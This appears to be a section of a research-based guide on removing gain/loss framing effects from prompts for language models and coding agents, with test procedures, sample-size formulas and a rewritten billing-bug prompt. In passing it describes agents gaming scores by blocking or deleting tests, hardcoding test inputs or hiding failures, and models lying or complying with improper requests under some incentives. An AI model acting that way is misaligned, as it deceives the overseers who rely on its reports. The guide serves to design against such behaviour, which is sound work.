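Developers can remove most of the framing effect from advice by putting the odds into one standard form before the model sees them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, this cut the share of recommendations that changed between the gain and loss frames from 34.2% to 6.7%. No remedy for scores and incentives has comparable evidence, so developers have to weigh several options and test the wording they choose.

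### Put the odds in a standard form

Suppose a user writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not leading to a good outcome. Before the model gives its advice, a program subtracts the stated probability from 100% and replaces the user's sentence with one that gives both figures, such as "The chance of a good outcome is 60%, and the chance of not getting one is 40%." The program produces the same sentence if the user mentions only the 60% chance of a good outcome.

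Zhang and colleagues compared this method with an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. They used 32 scenarios at four probabilities of success and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Increase in rated risk under the loss frame |
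|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to ignore framing | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities in standard form | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Two thirds of the changes remained despite the instruction. The instruction also included a request to point out any missing information, which could itself affect the advice, so a request only to ignore framing might work better or worse.

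The standard form works so well because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same text. The remaining 6.7% disagreement is close to the 7.1% between repeated runs of one prompt. The model itself is presumably as sensitive to framing as before.

The method could therefore hide a bias. The standard sentence mentions the good outcome first, which might push the advice towards "yes" for every user. A measure of consistency can't detect this, but swapping the two halves of the sentence would reveal it. The rewriting also discards any doubt that the user's own wording conveyed. And advice can be consistent but bad, since a model that answered "no" to everything would never change its recommendation.

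The method also needs a complete set of outcomes. If a treatment has a 20% chance of full recovery and a 50% chance of partial improvement, the prompt should also include what happens in the other 30% of cases. It should include the amounts at stake where the user knows them, because whether a 60% chance of success is good enough depends on what success and failure are worth.

### Describe the result both ways, but the points once

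A progress report to a coding agent can follow the same pattern: "All ten tests ran. Seven passed and three failed." "You lost 3 points" leaves out how many tests there were and whether any are still to run. Naming the failed tests should also help, although the evidence for keeping feedback focused on the task comes from studies of people. No study has tested whether describing a score both ways narrows the framing gap, so this advice is based on the results for probabilities.

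Putting both frames into the scoring rule is riskier because it can unintentionally change the rule. At one point per pass, seven passes and three failures score 7. Under "You earn a point for each pass and lose a point for each failure", the same results score 4. The second rule also gives a failed test −1 and an unrun test 0, so an agent could raise its score by preventing a difficult test from running.

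### State the threshold as well as the penalty

The wording in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives both a confidence threshold, t, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 80%, a prompt could say: "Answer if you are more than 80% confident. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4 and 'I don't know' scores 0." Including the threshold means the model doesn't have to work it out from the scores, and anyone reading the prompt can check that the threshold and penalty agree.

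But stating the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The small open models Moon tested barely responded when the threshold changed, while adding a line that named "I abstain" as a possible reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. So more abstention after adding a rule doesn't show that the model is following it. A better check is to ask the same questions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model should answer fewer questions at 90%, and none that it declined at 50%.

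Abstentions are also easy to undercount. Under the plain scoring rule in Moon's experiment, 12.7% of replies declined to answer in the first sentence, and another 7.7% amounted to abstentions without saying so in the first sentence. A search for "I don't know" at the start of each reply would have missed more than a third of the abstentions.

Developers have more control when they apply the threshold outside the model, as Moon also did. A program uses questions with known answers to convert the model's judgement of its own answer into a probability, and releases only answers whose probability is above the threshold.

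This takes an extra query per answer and a set of labelled questions. Moon varied the number of labelled questions using the released OLMo 3 7B, at a 75% threshold where a wrong answer loses 3 points and never answering scores 0. The average score was −0.042 with 100 labelled questions, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540. Without any conversion it was −0.887, so relying on the model's raw judgements was far worse than never answering. The labelled questions also need to resemble the ones the model will face, as Moon's trivia results showed.

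For developers who can train a model, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also describes a method for teaching it to adjust its decisions to a confidence target in the prompt, without an outside rule. An earlier method with the same aim failed to produce different behaviour for different targets, so anyone using this approach should test several targets.

### Build the incentive into the task

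Many prompts contain sentences such as "you are graded on accuracy". Zaman and colleagues found that incentives like this, which only restate a goal, had little effect on most models. In a bargaining game, however, a penalty that made lying unprofitable almost eliminated lying in five of six models. A developer who wants to discourage an action should therefore set a penalty that outweighs the benefit of taking it.

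The penalty needed to deter an action depends on how often the system catches it. Suppose an agent can gain 30 points by exaggerating and an audit catches one exaggeration in four. A 100-point penalty subtracts only 25 points on average, so exaggerating still raises the agent's expected score. The penalty has to exceed 120 points to make exaggerating a net loss.

A penalty like this requires reliable detection, and it works only on a model that takes it into account. Llama 3.3 70B hardly responded to the penalty in the bargaining game. The effect of a prohibition in the prompt also depends on the model. One version of the email task told the agents never to let a message's topic affect how they handled it. Llama still mishandled messages on a sensitive topic about 20 percentage points more often than other messages, while the gap for each of the other five models was below 6 points.

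Making the action impossible is safer where the developer controls the environment. Read-only test files stop an agent from editing the tests, whether or not the score influences its behaviour. But a restriction covers only the actions the developer thought of, and it can block legitimate work, such as fixing a test that is wrong.

### Explain why the desired action is safe

A model may choose badly because it misunderstands the rules, and a larger reward or penalty doesn't correct that. In the auctions in *Engineering Simplicity*, gain and loss frames didn't reliably improve bids. A short explanation that a bid affects whether the bidder wins, but not the price, reduced the average distance from the correct bid from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one reduced it to $1.29.

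The evidence for these two explanations is good but not conclusive. Both effects were statistically significant when tested as planned main comparisons, but narrowly missed significance after correction for all 20 prompts in the study. Explanations can also backfire if a model misreads them, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the "price to win" wording.

For a coding agent, the equivalent might be "If you can't pass a test, say so. You won't lose extra points for reporting it." Nobody has tested this wording. It also has to be true, so it doesn't belong in the prompt if a manager punishes every reported failure.

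Developers should judge such explanations by what the model does. After reading the short auction explanation, the models bid better, although none of their 600 plans repeated its main point. When another prompt asked them to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed.

### Using a loss frame to get more effort

The best argument for a loss frame is that it can make a model write more. In the experiment by Nahum and colleagues, threatening a loss of money made four of five older models write answers that were 4% to 17% longer. These answers also usually got better grades than answers written for a promised reward. But compared with no incentive, the threat did not raise any model's overall performance grade, and it clearly raised the effort grade only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer whose model writes 17% more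 pays 17% more for output, so the extra text has to be useful enough to justify the cost.

The main argument against a loss frame is that it might encourage a model to bend rules. In Margolin's study, Gemma 3 12B, acting as a silver trader, went along with 25% of improper requests when they mentioned losses and 10% when they mentioned gains. However, the requests came from another bank rather than from a scoring rule, and the result wasn't clear in a second model.

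The other warnings are inferred from studies of people. Car dealers who had to pay back unearned bonuses sold fewer cars, apparently because they protected particular bonuses at the expense of total sales. Students who could lose money overstated their scores more than students who could earn it. A coding agent could similarly delete a failing test, write code that recognises the test inputs or neglect work that no test covers. But no study has compared how often models do these things under matching gain and loss scores.

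On this evidence, a loss frame is a poor default. A developer who wants more checking can ask for specific checks, such as rerunning every test after the last edit. Direct requests for better work improved models' writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, and the prompt that made WUJI's debugging agent investigate further included a step-by-step method. A loss frame is easier to justify when the agent can raise its score only by doing better work, for example when it can't see or change the tests. Even then, the developer should check that more tests pass, not just that answers get longer.

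### A procedure for testing the wording

1. **Write out the payoffs.** List every result the agent could produce, including unrun tests, refusals and early stops, and calculate its score under each version. The final scores should be the same.

2. **Write the gain and loss versions.** Change only the sentence about the score. Add a neutral version, such as "The score runs from 0 if no tests pass to 10 if all pass, with one point for each test." If the neutral result is close to the gain result, the loss wording is probably causing most of the gap.

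3. **Paraphrase each version at least twice.** In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 5.5, which wasn't one of the tested models, wrote the paraphrases. Chandramouli and Gernand then checked that the numbers and the frame matched the originals. Their gaps varied greatly with the wording. Zaman and colleagues, by contrast, reworded their instructions about manipulation three times in two tasks, and the effects stayed within 20% of the original ones. A developer can't know in advance which case applies.

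4. **Include a version that changes the payoffs.** For example, raise a penalty until a different action becomes the best one. If the model doesn't respond to that either, the lack of a framing gap may only mean that it ignores the score.

5. **Repeat every prompt in new conversations.** Compare how often two runs of the same prompt disagree with how often a gain run and a loss run disagree. If the two rates are about the same, there is no sign of a framing effect.

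6. **Choose the outcome, the number of runs and the smallest gap that matters before seeing the results.** For a coding agent, useful outcomes are the number of hidden tests passed and the share of runs in which it breaks a rule.

### How many runs the test needs

The silver trader's rates of 10% and 25% make a useful example. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs per version is roughly:

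n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A developer needs about 100 runs per version to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 25% (7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97). Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200.

Several decisions in one episode don't count as separate runs, because the agent rereads its earlier decisions. If each episode has m decisions with an average correlation of r, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With six decisions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so a test that needs 97 independent runs needs 194 decisions, or about 33 episodes. If an agent always repeats its first decision, the factor is 6 and the test needs 97 episodes. The correlation is usually unknown beforehand, so the safest plan is to treat each episode as one observation and run about 100 episodes per version.

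Showing that a gap is small can take many more runs. Chandramouli and Gernand labelled a result "swayed" if the gap was at least 10 points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lay within 10 points of zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The "inconclusive" label prevents a noisy result from being mistaken for evidence of no effect.

The main comparison had 120 runs per frame. If a model chose the safe option half the time in both frames, the interval for the gap between frames would extend more than 12 points either side of zero, so the gap could never count as within the threshold. If there were truly no gap, the comparison would need about 525 runs per frame for an 80% chance that the result counts as within the threshold. About 100 would be enough if the model chose the safe option 95% of the time.

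The 10-point margin isn't suitable for every task. If an agent does 1,000 jobs a month and deletes a test 1 percentage point more often under one wording, it will delete tests in 10 extra jobs a month. If finding and repairing the damage takes an hour per job, the developer can decide whether 10 extra hours of work a month matter. The margin should be much smaller for actions that could harm someone.

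### A prompt rewritten

This prompt for a coding agent contains several common faults:

> Fix the bug in the billing code. You start with 10 points and lose one for each failed test and half a point for each step. If you finish below 8 points, we will replace you. Your performance metric is accuracy, so don't guess at the cause of the bug. Wrong explanations carry a heavy penalty.

A better version would be:

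> Fix the bug in the billing code. When you finish, a program will run ten tests, and your score will be the number that pass. A test that can't run counts as a failure. You may take up to 40 steps, and using fewer doesn't change your score. The test files are read-only. If you can't pass a test, or you think it is wrong, name it in your report. Reporting a test doesn't lower your score. Before you finish, run all the tests you can access and reread every file you changed. State the cause of the bug if you are more than 75% confident. Otherwise, write "cause unknown". This part has a separate score: 1 for the right cause, 0 for "cause unknown" and −3 for a wrong cause.

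| Original | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lose a point for each failed test | Score the number of passes, and count unrun tests as failures | The loss frame has no proven benefit, and an unrun test would have kept its point |
| Half a point off per step | A limit of 40 steps | The deduction could make a quick, worse program score higher than a careful one |
| Replacement below 8 points | Removed | The threat changes the payoffs, gives the agent a reason to hide failures and has no reliable benefit |
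| "Your performance metric is accuracy" | Specific checks before finishing | The original restates a goal, while the new line tells the agent what to do |
| Nothing about editing tests | Read-only files and free reporting | The restriction works even if the agent ignores the prompt, and the explanation makes honesty the safe choice |
| "A heavy penalty" for wrong explanations | A threshold, the matching penalty and a named way to decline | "Heavy" doesn't tell the agent how sure to be, while a 75% threshold matches a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 |

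The developer has to make the test files read-only in the system itself, since the sentence in the prompt doesn't enforce anything.

These two prompts differ in their payoffs as well as their wording, so comparing them would measure the effect of the whole rewrite. To test the framing alone, the developer can keep the new prompt and change only the score sentence, to "your score will start at 10 and fall by one for each test that doesn't pass". About 100 runs of each version would be enough to detect a difference in how often the agent tries to edit the test files, if that difference is as large as the silver trader's.
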